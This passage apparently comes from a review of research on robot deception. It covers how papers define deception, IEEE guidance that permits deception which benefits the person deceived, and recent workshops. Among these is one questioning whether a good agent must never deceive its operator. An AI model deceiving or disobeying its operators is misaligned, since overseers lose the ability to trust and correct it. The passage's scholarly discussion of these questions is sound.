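Implied definitions of deception would be harder to code than those of autonomy. If authors call a robot "autonomous" and mention that nobody was steering it, their meaning is fairly clear. But a reader may not be able to tell whether authors who call a path "deceptive" would still do so if the robot had swung left to avoid a pillar. Having one person annotate most papers, as Kim and colleagues did, would therefore be riskier here. It would be safer for two people to code the papers independently and publish a measure of their agreement.

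Counting how papers use a term also has limits. Only three papers support the category of intentional autonomy and four support physical autonomy, so the taxonomy partly reflects its authors' own view of what matters. A count of how papers use "deception" might show that most engineers do not require intention, but this would not prove the philosophers wrong.

The words "autonomy" and "deception" are also used differently. Kim and colleagues can keep six forms of autonomy side by side because each is a matter of degree, and a robot can have a lot of one and little of another. Calling a care robot deceptive, however, can sound like an accusation against its makers. Researchers who agree about how Paro affects people may still disagree about whether to call it deceptive. Their agreement would be enough for someone comparing experiments, but probably not for someone writing rules about care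 homes.

### Guidelines and workshops

Arkin complained in 2018 that researchers had no guidelines, and suggested that some might come from within robotics or from outside it. He noted that the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Intelligent and Autonomous Systems was already considering the matter. In its recommendations on systems that display or respond to emotion, the initiative says that deception may be acceptable when it benefits the person deceived and not the agent, for example in rescue work or in caring for older people and children. The designer must justify the deception, and an external authority such as a licensing body should certify the reasons.

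These recommendations make the distinction between self-oriented and other-oriented deception a test of what is permissible, so the problems with that distinction become practical. A certifier would have to decide, for instance, whether a robot that tells a confused patient a comforting story is helping the patient or saving the staff trouble. The test also could not apply to a robot that hides from soldiers, because military deception is not supposed to benefit the people it deceives.

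Recent workshops have sought agreement on particular problems. One announced by RRLab, and listed in IEEE's conference programme as "Robo-Identity", took place at Eindhoven University of Technology in August 2025. It covered robots with humanlike personas, some run by language models and others by a hidden human operator. The organisers used Danaher's three kinds of deception to describe the risks, and hoped to reach "a common consensus" on responsible design. Their topics included deception in HRI experiments, which can arise when participants wrongly think a robot is acting alone.

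*The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI* (Mirsky, 2025), the call for papers for a May 2026 workshop on autonomous agents, challenged a different assumption, that a good agent always obeys, works predictably and never deceives its operator. Here the person who might be deceived is the operator, rather than an enemy or a patient.

The organisers of the workshop on ethical deception, planned for August 2026 at the RO-MAN robotics conference in Japan, had done different kinds of work on the subject. Wagner had built the hiding robot, Sætra had criticised Danaher's classification, the Rossis had reviewed the experiments, and Kantwon Rogers and Andres Rosero had run some of them. The workshop's stated aim was a "shared understanding" of how robots might use deception to improve people's lives without exploiting their vulnerabilities.

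The suggested topics included mechanisms, applications, ethics, defences against deception and who decides who can be deceived. Common measures and definitions were not on the list, although the organisers welcomed other subjects. They focused on health care, education, care work and the home, which again mostly left out military and planning research. In May 2026 they confirmed a special issue of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, which had published Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek experiments 15 years earlier.
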